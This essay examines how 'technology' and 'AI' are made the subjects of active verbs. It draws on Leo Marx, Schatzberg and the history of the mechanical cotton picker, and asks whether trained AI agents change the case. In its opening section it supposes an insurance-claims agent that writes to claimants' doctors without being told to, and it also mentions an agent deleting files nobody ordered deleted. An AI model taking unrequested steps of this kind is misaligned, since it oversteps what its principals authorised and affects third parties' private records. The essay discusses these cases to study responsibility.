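# "Technology" and "AI" as Actors: How an Abstract Noun Hides Who Decides, and Whether Trained AI Agents Change the Case

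## The question and the words needed to discuss it

Historians and philosophers of technology have argued for decades over sentences in which a machine, or "technology" as a whole, does something to society. Critics say these sentences leave out the people who made the decisions. Many writers now make "AI" the subject of such sentences, and this raises a new issue because some AI programs carry out long tasks using steps that no person specified.

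"The cotton-picking machine transformed the South" is a stock generalisation about American history, and "AI takes over functions" is a common claim in talk about business and government. In both sentences, the subject of the active verb is something people made, and a reader can ask who did what.

The machine picked cotton, but engineers designed it, a company built and sold it, landowners bought it and stopped hiring people to pick by hand, and families who had lost their living moved away. A writer who says the machine "transformed the South" credits it with all of this. The cultural historian Leo Marx (2010), in *Technology*, takes a longer version of that sentence as an example of how writers draw attention away from the social and political relations behind an upheaval.

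As for the second sentence, suppose that the function is approving small claims at an insurance company. Executives decided to automate the work, a supplier configured the software, and managers eliminated the jobs. The software now reads the claims and issues the payments, much as the picker picked the cotton. But suppose a manager then instructs the program to clear a backlog by Friday, and it begins writing to claimants' doctors for missing records, which nobody told it to do. The manager set the deadline, the supplier gave the program access to email, and a developer trained it. All three affected the outcome, but none of them chose that step. One natural answer is that the program chose it. The question here is whether that answer simply describes what happened or repeats the mistake about the cotton picker.

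### Four terms

An abstraction is a word or idea that leaves out particulars so that people can talk about many things at once. For example, "Rents rose last year" summarizes thousands of leases, and readers understand that rents don't act on their own.

Reification means treating a set of relations or activities among people as if it were a thing with a life of its own. "The market wanted higher rents" reifies the market, when in fact landlords asked for more money and tenants paid it. Leo Marx takes the idea from the Hungarian philosopher György Lukács, who wrote of a "phantom-objectivity" that conceals the underlying relation between people. Most abstractions are never reified, but Marx argues that vague ones are the most likely to be, and "technology" is especially vague.

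Agency is the capacity to act, but "act" has a wide sense and a narrow one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes both. In the wide sense, one thing acts on another whenever it causes a change in it, as in "the acid acted on the metal". In the narrow and more usual sense, agency means performing intentional actions, typically for reasons, as in "she switched on the light to read". If the light also alerts a burglar, then on the standard view alerting the burglar is also her action, though she didn't intend it, because it resulted from something she did intentionally. The encyclopedia also allows for simpler kinds of agency in organisms that may have no mental representation of their goals. Philosophers disagree about which tests a being must pass to count as an agent, and about whether agency belongs to the being itself or is something others ascribe to it. The two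 senses of "act" cause much confusion in arguments about AI, where a speaker often means only that a program produced an effect, but the listener takes this to mean that the program had a purpose.

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and drives social change. An example is the claim that computers were always going to empty the typing pools, whatever anyone decided. A person can accept one part of this view without the other, for example by thinking that the car reshaped cities but that governments could have built different roads. Scholars mostly use the label for views they reject, which makes it easy to dismiss a modest claim by giving it the same name as an extreme one.

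Reification, a way of speaking and thinking, can occur without determinism, a theory that may be true or false, and the reverse is also possible. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), by the historian G. Pascal Zachary, finds a determinist picture of AI in a video lecture on jobs by the American senator Bernie Sanders, who describes AI as an outside force acting on society. Yet Zachary reports that in the same lecture Sanders calls for a 32-hour week without loss of pay and for higher taxes on the wealthy. Someone who thought the outcome was fixed would have no reason to ask for either. So the grammar of a sentence is weak evidence of what its speaker believes about human choice.

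### What "AI" may name

"Technology" is vague because it covers so much. "AI" is vague for the same reason, and speakers also use it for things of quite different kinds, often within a single paragraph. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, list computational methods, individual models, applications, research programmes, infrastructures and speculative future systems. They argue that the word does not refer to any single, well-defined class of objects. Three of its uses matter most for the question of who acts.

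In its widest sense, "AI" means a whole field and industry, including its laboratories, chip makers, investors, data centres, customers and products. This is a sociotechnical system, meaning machines together with the organisations, skills, money, rules and people that make them work. "AI is straining the power grid" uses the word in this sense, because companies are building data centres that draw electricity from the grid.

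"AI" may also mean one AI model. A model gets its behaviour from training on data and feedback, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote out. The model is a very large file of numbers, and it does nothing until someone runs it. Most people use models only through products such as ChatGPT, in which a company has combined several models with a chat window, content filters and access to the web.

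The word may also mean one running AI agent, which is an AI model that someone has set up to pursue a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to results. This requires extra software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding. The model produces a next step, such as opening a web page or running a piece of code, and the scaffolding carries it out and feeds the result back. The model then uses that result to produce another step, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or somebody stops it.

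The same model can run as thousands of agents at once, so an agent is not the same thing as a model. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, gives the example of a person who asks for a routine improvement to a computer network. The request starts a large number of agents, most of which exist only for that request. The person never learns that many of them existed. "The AI did it" may therefore not identify anything, even when the speaker means only running programs.

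"Agent" has several meanings. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) includes it among the terms that have both a narrow technical definition and a much richer everyday meaning drawn from human life. An engineer can call a program an agent because it runs in the loop just described, without implying that it has purposes. In the commercial sense, an agent acts on behalf of another person or organisation, called its principal, as an estate agent does for a seller.

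"AI takes over functions" means something different in each of these three uses. If "AI" means the industry, the sentence is shorthand for suppliers selling software and employers reorganising work around it, and the charge of reification looks strong. If it means a model, the sentence hardly makes sense, because a model is a file and a file takes over nothing. If it means a running agent at the insurance company, the sentence describes a program that now handles claims, and who picked the letter to the doctor is a real question.

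Evidence about AI in one sense therefore also settles little about AI in another. If an agent departs from its instructions in a test, that does not show that the AI industry has a will of its own. Critics are right to point to the boards and investors behind the industry, but the existence of those people does not show that a given agent selects none of its own steps. Luccioni and LaCroix similarly warn that a claim about one system called "AI" may not hold for the next. Their warning applies to people who doubt machine agency as much as to those who believe in it.

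### How a trained system differs from a hand-written one

Programmers write an ordinary program line by line. If the insurer's old software sent every claim above 5,000 dollars to a supervisor, somebody typed that rule, and somebody else could find and change it. Developers instead train a model, starting with a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that at first produces only noise. They run text through the network, have it predict what comes next, and measure how far off the prediction was. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Later, people or automatic checks score the model's answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The trained model can sort insurance claims even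 though nobody wrote it a rule about them.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, contrasts generative AI with a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a human specifically programmed that in. He says generative AI is "grown" more than built, a phrase he borrows from Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that models learn their own strategies during training, that these strategies are encoded in the billions of computations behind each word, and that the developers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

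Both statements describe training accurately, though they come from a company that sells such models, and a reader may suspect that an air of mystery helps sales. If nobody wrote the rule, then no programmer chose this particular output in advance, but it doesn't follow that the program chose it. Amodei compares the process to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, and nobody writes out a plant's shape or credits the plant with having decided on it. People also keep a great deal of control over the conditions: they pick the data, decide what earns a high score, attach the tools and choose where to use the model. Training therefore rules out "whoever programmed it" as an easy answer to "who did it?", but several other answers remain possible.

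### Why the wording matters

The historian Yuval Noah Harari told a television interviewer that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent". Margaryan (2025) quotes and rejects this remark in *AI is not an agent*, arguing that an agent acts with forethought and intention and can monitor and reflect on its own conduct, and that machines currently can do none of this. Margaryan holds that AI should remain a tool under human control. Following the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, Margaryan adds that talk that seems to give agency to machines actually gives it to the people who design and control them.

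On this side, the worry is about blame and remedy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of what goes wrong when people describe language models in human terms, warns that "the AI decided" changes who appears to be in control. The law holds persons and organisations responsible, but a company that can point to its "agent" can direct complaints away from itself. Part of this claim concerns how readers and listeners respond, which experiments can test. Luccioni and LaCroix go further. They argue that people who fear AI as one autonomous being repeat a picture that the companies promote, since a product that could end civilisation must be powerful, and that the concrete harms of particular systems are neglected meanwhile. They mention protesters who wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, a research institute in Montréal.

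They also conclude that if "AI" names no unified class of technologies, policy meant to govern "AI" must fail. That seems too strong, because "drug" covers both aspirin and heroin, and legislators handle the difference by writing definitions and schedules. Still, a rule that does not specify whether it governs firms, models or running agents will probably fail to regulate what it was meant to.

The opposite worry is that banning such sentences would hide something real. Suppose an editor changes "the agent deleted the files" to "the company deleted the files". If nobody at the company ordered the deletion, expected it or knew of it, the new sentence is misleading too. Investigators who relied on it would look for an order that nobody gave, when they should be examining how the program came to delete the files and whether it will do so again.

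*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) defends this position in general terms. It defines an actor as anything whose patterned operations have effects that others must treat as decisions or actions, and argues that AI systems meet this definition but markets do not. It says that reserving the word "actor" for humans "obscures more than it clarifies", because doing so hides where authority now lies. The definition is much less demanding than Margaryan's, and a critic will reply that it depends on how people treat a system, when the habit of treating systems as actors is what is in dispute. Still, the definition does exclude some things, and under it "the market wanted higher rents" wrongly presents a market as an actor.

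The advice to look for the human behind the machine may not always work. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that keeps running after its owner dies, or whose owner hides behind anonymous shell companies. A search for the responsible person might then find nobody. One could answer that the law should forbid running an agent without a registered owner. *How to Count AIs* proposes something similar, a legal entity called the "A-corp" that would represent a whole swarm of agents and that victims could trace to a responsible human.

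The proposal has something in common with both camps, because it treats what agents do as conduct that somebody must track, but does so to hold people to account. Someone can be responsible for an act without performing it, as a dog's owner can be for a bite. A person could therefore accept that the insurer's program picked the step of writing to the doctors and still hold the insurer responsible. Whether "picked" is the right word for what the program did is a separate question from whether using it makes people less likely to hold the insurer responsible.

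## How "technology" came to name a force in history

The word "technology" is centuries old, but few people used it for machines and industry in general before 1900. During the Industrial Revolution, people spoke instead of "the mechanic arts", "machinery", "inventions" and "improvements". The historians Leo Marx and Schatzberg have tried to explain why "technology" replaced these terms, and what changed when it did. Marx published his explanation in a 1997 essay and revised it in 2010, partly in response to evidence from Schatzberg's *Technik Comes to America* (2006).

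### A branch of learning

The Greek *techne* means an art or craft, and the ending "-ology" marks a branch of learning. Scholars combined the two in Latin in the sixteenth century. Pearson (2018), in *The Art and Science of 'Technology'*, an article based on an interview with Schatzberg, explains that the word first meant a system for classifying the arts, both mechanical and liberal. Marx dates its arrival in English to the seventeenth century, when it meant the study of the mechanic arts or a treatise on them. "Geology" still mostly means the study of rocks, though people also use it for the rocks themselves, as in "the geology of Wales". The meaning of "technology" has shifted much further from the study to the things studied.

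Edward Hazen's *Popular Technology; or, Professions and Trades* (New York, 1841) clearly uses the word in its old sense, with chapters on the miller, the baker and the confectioner.

Historians long believed that Jacob Bigelow, an American physician and botanist who taught at Harvard, had used the modern sense even earlier. In 1829 he published his lectures as *Elements of Technology*. He wrote in the preface that the practical applications of science had never employed so much talent and enterprise, and that he had adopted the name "Technology" for "such an undertaking". In the shortened form that Marx quoted in 1997, the undertaking seems to be applied science itself, so the word names what engineers and manufacturers were doing.

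In the full preface, however, Bigelow is naming a very broad school subject. Between the two remarks, he complains that college courses neglect the subject and that students can hardly follow the technical terms in a modern travel book. His undertaking is to teach those students, and he uses "technology" for "the various topics" that belong to it. Marx quotes this phrase with "aspects" instead of "topics". The book has chapters on sculpture and painting as well as metallurgy, and about five pages on railways, between bridges and canals. When Bigelow reissued the lectures in 1840, he called them *The useful arts*.

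In 2010 Marx withdrew the claim and listed himself among the scholars who had been wrong. Their mistake, which is easy to make when you know what a word later came to mean, had made the modern concept look about seventy years older than it was.

The founders of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who chose its name in 1861, also used the word in its old sense, to mean higher technical education. The Oxford English Dictionary's first example of the modern sense dates from 1859, but that usage stayed rare. Arnold Toynbee lectured on the Industrial Revolution in 1880 and 1881 without using the word. Karl Marx made some striking remarks about technology in a footnote of *Capital*, but in his chapter on machinery he used phrases like "factory mechanism". The Encyclopaedia Britannica still had no entry for the word in 1911.

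By then the American economist Thorstein Veblen had been writing about "the machine technology" for several years, and the historian Charles Beard later took up the word. Leo Marx thinks the word became popular outside universities in the 1930s. David Nye (2021), reviewing Schatzberg's later book in the journal *Technology and Culture*, puts its general acceptance nearer the middle of the century. Marx cautioned in 1997 that he had not studied the original sources as fully as an authoritative history would require, so his dates are best taken as rough.

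### Progress becomes machinery

Marx explains the change by saying that mid-nineteenth-century Americans faced a "semantic void", a new social reality they had no word for. One of the two causes he gives is a change in what people meant by progress.

Benjamin Franklin, Thomas Jefferson, the Marquis de Condorcet and other eighteenth-century republicans understood progress as freeing people from kings, aristocrats and churches. They admired inventions as a means to that end. Franklin turned down a patent on his new stove because, he said, people who benefit from others' inventions should be glad to serve others with their own. Someone who thinks this way will always ask whether a new machine has made anyone freer or better off.

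By the 1840s many Americans counted inventions such as the railway as progress in themselves. On 17 November 1847 Senator Daniel Webster spoke at the opening of a new stretch of railway in Lebanon, New Hampshire. He called the era "altogether new", pointed to steam power and the electric telegraph, and declared that the progress of the age had "almost outstripped human belief". The passage that Marx quotes contains nothing about liberty or government. Marx connects this view of progress with the factory owners, merchants and financiers Webster spoke for. They thought the republican revolution had already succeeded, and they stood to profit from railways. The merchants who launched the textile mills at Lowell, Massachusetts, worried about conditions in their factories, but they expected private charity to meet their obligations and further invention to bring prosperity to everyone.

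Some contemporaries objected. Webster had treated means and ends as the same thing, but Henry Thoreau, who was living beside Walden Pond that year, distinguished them when he wrote that modern inventions were "improved means to an unimproved end".

The available words were too humble to express this change in ideas. Educated people had ranked the "useful" or "mechanic" arts below the fine arts since antiquity, and the phrase brought to mind men with dirty hands at a workbench. Marx argues that people who now saw machines as the driving force of history wanted a grander word, and "technology" sounded scientific and academic. "The useful arts" had also covered weaving as well as steam engines, but Oldenziel argues in *Making Technology Masculine* (1999) that between 1870 and 1945 men claimed technology as their own territory, and machines became its emblem while fabrics, which people associated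 with women, did not.

Webster's speech is weak evidence of a void in the language. Marx gives much weight to Webster's insistence that nobody could describe what was happening, but orators often say that words fail them, and Marx himself identifies this as a rhetorical device. He also assumes that there was a void and then looks for its causes. Henry Adams, writing in 1907 about the same upheaval, used "energy", "power" and "forces", which Marx finds more accurate and telling than "technology". If better words were available, the lack of a word cannot be the only reason "technology" caught on, and its social standing may explain more.

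### The machine becomes a system

The other cause is easier to check, because it concerns how industry worked. Early in the Industrial Revolution, people could point to an invention. A spinning jenny or a steam engine stood in one place, and a manufacturer could buy one. A railway was a different sort of thing. Besides the locomotive, Marx lists five things that it needed:

1. other equipment, including carriages, stations, bridges, tunnels, signals and a huge network of track;
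2. a business corporation with a large amount of capital;
3. specialised knowledge, such as railway engineering and telegraphy;
4. a trained workforce of engineers, firemen, brakemen, conductors and telegraphers, large enough to keep trains running day and night in all weathers;
5. changes in rules and institutions, such as standard track gauges and a national system of time zones.

The locomotive became the symbol of the railway, but it was only a small, if indispensable, part of it. If a train ran late, the fault might lie with the boiler, the signalman, the timetable or a board of directors that had put off repairs. "Machinery" was a poor name for a system that depended on all of these. Telegraph networks, electric power and city water systems followed the same pattern, and public corporations with professional managers displaced the family firm. Railways also drew on scientific training.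 Many of their engineers had studied at the military academy at West Point, whereas earlier inventors had often been practical mechanics with little formal training. By the last quarter of the nineteenth century, the electrical and chemical industries had combined science with manufacturing on a large scale.

Marx uses the car to show that such a system has no clear edge. Automotive technology surely includes the engine and the chassis, but it must also include the assembly lines and factories, the engineers and their knowledge, the shareholders, the dealers and the repair shops. One could reasonably add the roads, the trucking companies, the makers of glass, rubber and steel, and the mines that supply them. One could also add the global oil industry, which Marx describes as an offspring of the car that probably outgrew its parent at one point. He suggests that the car once provided perhaps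 a sixth of American jobs, but any such figure depends on which of these industries are counted.

He concludes that asking about the "impact" of the car on society is a bit like asking about the impact of bones on the body. This is true of "technology" in the wide sense, which already includes the roads, the jobs and the oil companies, and so leaves little of society for it to affect. But the comparison goes too far, because a historian can still study what happened in a farming town after its residents bought cars. There, "cars" means certain vehicles, and the town existed before them.

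People switch between the narrow and wide senses of "technology" without noticing. A locomotive could not ruin a canal company without a railway corporation that had investors, cheap fares and allies in the legislature. Yet someone who hears that "railway technology" ruined the canals is likely to picture the locomotive and credit it with what the corporation did. Marx calls the concept "hazardous" partly for this reason.

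### What German supplied

Schatzberg argues that "technology" came to fill this gap in the language when Veblen brought its new meaning over from German. In the nineteenth century, "technology" and its German cognate both meant the study of the practical arts. German writers also had *Technik*, which from the second half of the century meant the practical arts themselves, especially those of engineers and modern industry. English had a possible equivalent in "technics", which Nye describes as a rival term until the 1930s. But Veblen, who read the German social theorists, gave the meaning of *Technik* to "technology". He was adding a second meaning to the name of an existing field, whereas the researchers who coined "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s were naming a new one.

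The Germans had already argued about whether *Technik* drives history. The sociologist Werner Sombart held that culture could shape technical change or hold it back, but simpler accounts displaced his. Schatzberg believes something similar happened in America. He considers Veblen's concept of technology sophisticated and ahead of its time, but thinks most scholars who borrowed it missed its subtleties. In the late 1920s, Beard gave it a determinist meaning and tied it firmly to progress. Webster had expressed the same faith by pointing to particular inventions, the railway and the telegraph, while Beard used the single word "technology" for all of them.

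Marx quotes Veblen's claims that the machine "throws out anthropomorphic habits of thought" and "compels the adaptation of the workman to his work". The machine is the subject of both verbs, and the factory owner, who bought it and set its pace, does not appear. Yet Veblen also writes that the machine technology has a "scheme of knowledge", which no piece of hardware could have. He seems to mean a way of working and thinking that people pick up on the job, much as an accountant may come to see everything as profit and loss. On that reading, the concept already includes people, and Veblen is claiming that one human practice changes another. A hasty reader could still see only a machine that compels, so Veblen's wording may have contributed to the cruder version that Schatzberg blames on his successors.

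In the 1930s, the Technocracy movement spread the idea that engineers might replace politicians. It drew on Veblen's earlier writings, including a 1921 book that sketched a "soviet of technicians". Veblen died in 1929, although Marx describes him as an associate of the movement in the 1930s. The critic Lewis Mumford rejected the idea of an autonomous technology and argued for the importance of human agency in *Technics and Civilization*, which he wrote after spending several months of 1932 reading about *Technik* at the Deutsches Museum in Munich. The book was influential for decades, but Nye reports that writers after 1945 increasingly treated technology either as a force that moves by itself or as a neutral instrument. According to Schatzberg, the small group of scholars who founded the Society for the History of Technology in 1958 seemed unaware that the word "technology" had a history.

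Schatzberg extended this account in his book *Technology: Critical History of a Concept* (2018), which starts with the ancient Greeks. Reviewers largely accept it. Nye expects it to remain the definitive study for a long time, and the historian Rosalind Williams says much the same in a promotional comment on the publisher's page. Marieke Hendriksen (2019) writes in the journal *Ambix* that technology in the book turns out to be "many things to many people through many centuries".

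In *Eric Schatzberg, Technology* (2024), Daniel Wilson calls the book a landmark but also raises the most useful doubts about it. He asks whether a single line of descent through Veblen can account for a word so common and so varied in meaning. Britain's place in Schatzberg's account is also unclear, because he sometimes treats it as interchangeable with the United States. Yet Britain had its own line of writers on mechanism, from Thomas Carlyle to John Ruskin and William Morris, and its own tradition of technical education. The dictionary's example from 1859 gives some support to the first doubt, since Veblen began publishing on the subject decades later. Schatzberg treats such early uses as anomalies, and their absence from Toynbee and the Britannica suggests that they were at least uncommon.

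Wilson also expects some readers to object to Schatzberg's use of Google Ngrams, a tool that charts how often a word appears in scanned books. The charts can show when "technology" became frequent but not whether writers meant a field of study or a power station, and the argument is about that change of meaning.

### The word or the tradition

Marx and Schatzberg agree that the modern meaning of "technology" is recent, that Veblen did much to introduce it, and that people then began to speak of technology as if it moved by itself. They differ on why there was a "semantic void" for the word to fill. Marx says that railways and power networks were new things without a name, while Schatzberg, who borrows the phrase from Marx, says that an old thing had lost its name.

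"Art" had once covered all practical skill. In 1829 Bigelow could still write that building a ship, constructing a watch and painting a picture "are all operations of art". As "art" shrank to mean fine art and "science" came to mean theory, neither word covered the shipbuilder's skill. The two explanations are compatible, and stronger together. If "art" had kept its broad meaning, people might have extended it to the railway and gone on using a word that implies a person with a skill. In Pearson's article, Schatzberg observes that artists do art, but most people hesitate when asked who does technology.

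Schatzberg wants to keep the word and reform it. He defines technology as "the set of practices humans use to transform the material world". His short manifesto aims to reclaim the word from determinists and from scholars who see technology as a mere means to ends set by others. He calls the latter view "instrumental" and his own "cultural". Wilson wonders whether historians need another pair of categories. Leo Marx had been harsher about the word. In 1997 he called the concept almost completely vacuous when used in general terms, and wrote that technology is "not an entity at all". He thought the vagueness that makes the word so easy to reify had also helped it replace competing terms. Marx saw the hazard in the word itself, while Schatzberg attributes it to one tradition of using the word.

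The evidence mostly favours Schatzberg. Carlyle proclaimed an "Age of Machinery" in 1829, the same year that Bigelow was using "technology" for a course of lectures. Marx's sentence about the cotton-picking machine does not contain the word, and German determinists wrote about *Technik*. People can evidently make this mistake without the word "technology", and Mumford wrote about the same broad subject without making it. Marx himself sees the danger especially in sentences that make the singular noun the subject of an active verb, which is a habit in how people use the word.

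His point about vagueness still has some merit. If someone says that the locomotive ruined the canal company, a listener can object that the locomotive did not set the fares. It is much harder to object to "technology ruined the canal company" because "technology" does not name a specific thing.

One way to test such sentences is to replace the word "technology" with Schatzberg's definition. In 1998 an editorial in *Business Week* called technology "a relentless force that creates and destroys with little pity". With the definition substituted, the sentence becomes a claim that a set of human practices is relentless and has little pity, and a reader will want to know whose practices they are. But few people have this definition in mind when they read the word, and the editorial did not supply it.

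## How an abstraction is turned into an actor

When *Business Week* called technology a relentless force, its editors probably didn't mean to hide anyone. In his 2010 essay, Leo Marx traces such sentences to ordinary habits of speech. He describes five, without numbering them, and each makes the next one easier.

Speakers begin by using one noun for very different things. Marx points out that people now have some technology for everything they make or do, so "technology" covers dentistry and bookkeeping as well as railways and nuclear weapons.

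Nobody can picture a collection like that, so people picture a machine instead. A reactor stands for nuclear technology and a mobile phone for information technology. The power company's shareholders and the officials who licensed the reactor are part of nuclear technology too, but they don't come to mind.

The noun then becomes the subject of an active verb. In August 1997 Marx complained in the *Times Literary Supplement* that writers described almost every major trend, from rising productivity to the extinction of species, as "driven by technology". McCarty (1997) quotes the complaint in *technology personified*, a message to a mailing list for humanities scholars, and adds that a noun used this way becomes something like a person, often an image of what we fear. That September the *New York Times Magazine* ran a special issue on "What Technology Is Doing to Us". Marx found such phrases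 in what he calls an unscientific survey, so they show that the habit exists but not how common it is.

A sentence with "technology" as its subject is grammatically complete without any mention of the people who made the decisions. According to Marx, most technologies in a capitalist economy are private property, so their owners decide how to use them, or corporate managers and government officials with much the same powers do. The law makes these people hard to identify, even for someone who tries. Few people who see a power station, for example, can work out who controls it and on what terms.

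Finally, Marx thinks, citizens stop expecting to have a say. Belief in technology as the main force shaping the future relieves them of "onerous decision-making obligations" and adds to their sense of political impotence. They also come to judge by technical standards and neglect moral and political ones. For example, a town council that compares two face-recognition systems on accuracy and price has skipped the question of whether to watch the town square. Marx gives no evidence that wording has this effect, and the influence could run the other way. People who already have little power over employers and governments may find that such sentences fit their experience.

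Marx considers the problem worse when the subject is technology in general than when it is a named machine. The cotton picker went on sale in a known year, so historians can check a claim about it against what happened before and after. "Technology" has no such date, because it includes the hand picker's sack and the mule as well as the machine that replaced them. Whatever had happened, some technology could have been credited with it. Marx concludes, "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen." "The economy" is just as broad, but it doesn't bring physical objects to mind. Marx wrote in 1997 that people reify "technology" so readily because they identify it closely with tools and machines.

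He is less clear about particular machines. He objects to treating them as "causal agents" because this diverts attention from people, but that reason is compatible with a machine having made a difference.

### Commodity fetishism and phantom objectivity

The idea that people mistake their relations with one another for properties of things goes back to Karl Marx. In *Capital* (1867), he called this mistake the fetishism of commodities, after religious objects that worshippers credit with powers. Suppose a coat sells for the same price as twenty yards of linen. That rate depends on how weavers and tailors work and on the fact that they produce for sale. It looks like a property of the coat, as warmth is, but a coat that a household makes for its own use is just as warm and has no price.

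Karl Marx thought economists made a similar mistake about machines. In *Marx's 'Capital', Philosophy and Political Economy*, Pilling (1980) explains that Marx attacked attempts to understand capital from the technical nature of equipment, because they confused what an instrument does in production with its social form. A loom weaves cloth whoever owns it, but it is capital only when an owner hires other people to work it for profit. The same distinction applies to John Rust's cotton picker, which had a cooperative community in Louisiana as an early investor. If a cooperative of pickers had owned the finished machine, it could have spared them the stooping without taking away their income.

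Fetishism is more than an error, because weavers and tailors who never meet do deal with one another through prices, and understanding this does not lower the price of a coat.

In *History and Class Consciousness* (1923), Lukács extended the idea from goods to society as a whole. Feenberg (2011), in *Rethinking Reification*, gives the examples of a stock-market investor, who tries to profit from trends without hoping to control them, and a factory worker who tends an automatic machine. Each treats a human arrangement as a "second nature" with fixed laws and looks for personal advantage within it. Lukács adds that people keep such arrangements going by adapting to them, so their "phantom objectivity" is more than an illusion. In 1967 he criticised his younger self for confusing reification with objectivity in general, though Feenberg thinks the book does not make this mistake.

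Leo Marx borrows a phrase from Lukács but writes mostly about the word "technology", so his remedy is mild. He wants to expose the hazards of the concept, which would not have restored the job of a cotton picker who already knew which planter had bought the machine that replaced him. Lukács expected reification to end only when workers changed society. Feenberg gives up on revolution but still wants democratic control over technology, not just clearer language about it.

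### The cotton picker and the Great Migration

In full, Leo Marx's example is the claim that the cotton-picking machine transformed southern farming and "set off the Great Migration of black farm workers to northern cities". He doesn't say what a better sentence would be, but one can build it in five steps:

1. Separate the events that the sentence runs together.
2. Date each event.
3. Name the people whose decisions brought it about, and what else they could have done.
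4. State what the machine physically did.
5. Estimate how much would have been different without it.

The words "set off" are wrong because the migration began more than thirty years before factories mass-produced a mechanical picker in the late 1940s. Collins (2020), in *The Great Migration of Black Americans from the US South*, dates the migration from 1910 to 1970. Nearly 90 percent of Black Americans lived in the South in 1910, and less than half did by 1970. Even in 1951, machines picked only about a tenth of the American crop. The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, more carefully describes the machine as "contributing to the Great Migration" in the 1950s in its label for a *Self-Propelled Cotton Picker, 1950*.

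Northern employers and Black southerners started the Great Migration. Black southerners had long faced low pay, violence and the loss of the vote, but northern employers apparently preferred European immigrants while they could get them. During the First World War, factories needed more workers just as immigration from Europe fell, so employers turned to the South. According to Collins, people kept moving north because firms that had hired Black workers were readier to do so again, migrants sent information and help to relatives and friends, and the *Chicago Defender*, a Black newspaper that circulated widely in the South, encouraged its readers to come. Far more people left in the 1920s than in the 1910s.

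Then, in the 1930s, the federal government paid landowners to plant less cotton. In *The Transformation of Southern Agriculture and the Migration of Blacks and Whites*, the sociologist Neil Fligstein argues that this gave large owners the capital to buy tractors and made it more profitable to farm big tracts with machines and wage labour. The owners displaced most of their tenants, Black and white. Tractors could plough but not pick cotton, and these families lost the land they farmed well before anyone could buy a mechanical picker.

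The makers of the mechanical cotton picker needed decades and a lot of money. According to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *John Daniel Rust (1892–1954)*, Rust showed his machine at Stoneville, Mississippi, in August 1936. It knocked some of the cotton to the ground and mixed leaves into the rest. Cotton Grower's *Out of Necessity Comes Invention* reports that a Jackson newspaper wanted the machine sunk in the Mississippi River, for fear of mass unemployment. Rust promised 500 machines for the following year but couldn't finance them. International Harvester, a Chicago manufacturer, spent $5.25 million on its own design over two decades and had a model ready in 1942. Steel was scarce, and in 1943 the War Production Board refused the company permission to build a factory. The company began large-scale production in Memphis after the war.

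Planters responded to the machine very differently. *Better Opportunities or Worse?* (Grove and Heinicke 2003) reports that the Hopson plantation in Mississippi picked its whole crop with experimental machines from 1944, while Lee Wilson and Company, with 50,000 acres in Arkansas, began only in the late 1950s. Some planters felt obliged to keep their workers and replaced only those who left. Planters also had a practical reason to wait, because weeding was still done best by hand until the late 1950s. Others promoted the change together. *Lay Down the Shovel and Hoe* (Jerome 2020), a thesis on the Delta Council in Mississippi, argues that the council's reformers wanted modern farming while keeping racial segregation, and that the prosperity they promised reached only the local elite.

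With its actors restored, Marx's example becomes much longer:

> During the First World War, northern employers who could no longer get enough European workers hired Black southerners, who then helped others follow them north. In the 1930s the federal government paid landowners to plant less cotton, and large owners bought tractors and evicted their tenants. From the late 1940s, International Harvester and its rivals sold planters cotton-picking machines. As machine picking became cheaper, planters stopped hiring people to pick cotton, and some of those people joined the millions who had already left the South.

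People who lived through the last part described it both ways. *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove, 2008) takes its title from Hughley Jones of Panola County, Mississippi, who said those words in a documentary film. In the same film, Mae Bertha Carter said she left the farm after "they started usin' the cotton pickers", using "they" to refer to unspecified people.

### How much was due to the machine

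Economists have tried to separate the "push" of the machine from the "pull" of better pay elsewhere. Peterson and Kislev (1986), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, attributed 79 percent of the fall in hand picking to higher wages outside farming and 21 percent to cheaper machine harvesting. Holley (2000), in *The Second Great Emancipation*, also denied that the machine had pushed workers off the land, but his split was closer, at 60 to 40.

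Grove and Heinicke reversed the emphasis. Their simplest evidence is that piece rates for picking fell by 31 percent in real terms between 1949 and 1964. If better jobs had drawn pickers away faster than planters stopped needing them, planters would have had to raise piece rates. The demand for pickers must therefore have fallen faster than the supply.

Grove and Heinicke also criticise the earlier method. Peterson and Kislev began their analysis in 1930, long before anyone could buy a picker, so they had to infer what machine picking would have cost from the price of harvesting wheat. They also compared only two influences, wages and machines, so their percentages are shares of the combined effect of those two, not of the whole decline. When Grove and Heinicke applied this method to their own data, they too found that wages mattered about three times as much as machines, but wages accounted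 for only 26 percent of the actual decline and machines for 10 percent. In their three other versions of the analysis, the machine's share was between 47 and 65 percent.

Heinicke and Grove (2005) later considered the South and the West separately in *Labor Markets, Regional Diversity, and Cotton Harvest Mechanization*. The distinction matters here because the Great Migration started from the South.

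| Estimate | Area and years | Cheaper machine picking | Higher non-farm wages | Falling cotton prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and Kislev | Cotton states, 1930–64 | 21% | 79% | Not included |
| Holley | Cotton states, 1949–64 | 40% | 60% | Not included |
| Grove and Heinicke | 12 states, 1949–64 | 10–65% | Up to 26% | 3–21% |
| Heinicke and Grove | 9 southern states, 1949–64 | 41% | 11% | 24% |

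The shares in the last two rows need not add up to 100, because other things also changed. Rising yields, for instance, meant more cotton to pick on each acre. The table also omits the Soil Bank, a federal scheme that paid farmers to take land out of crops in 1956–58 and 1964. The economists could not measure its effect year by year, but they estimate that hand picking in the South was about 16 percent lower while the scheme ran.

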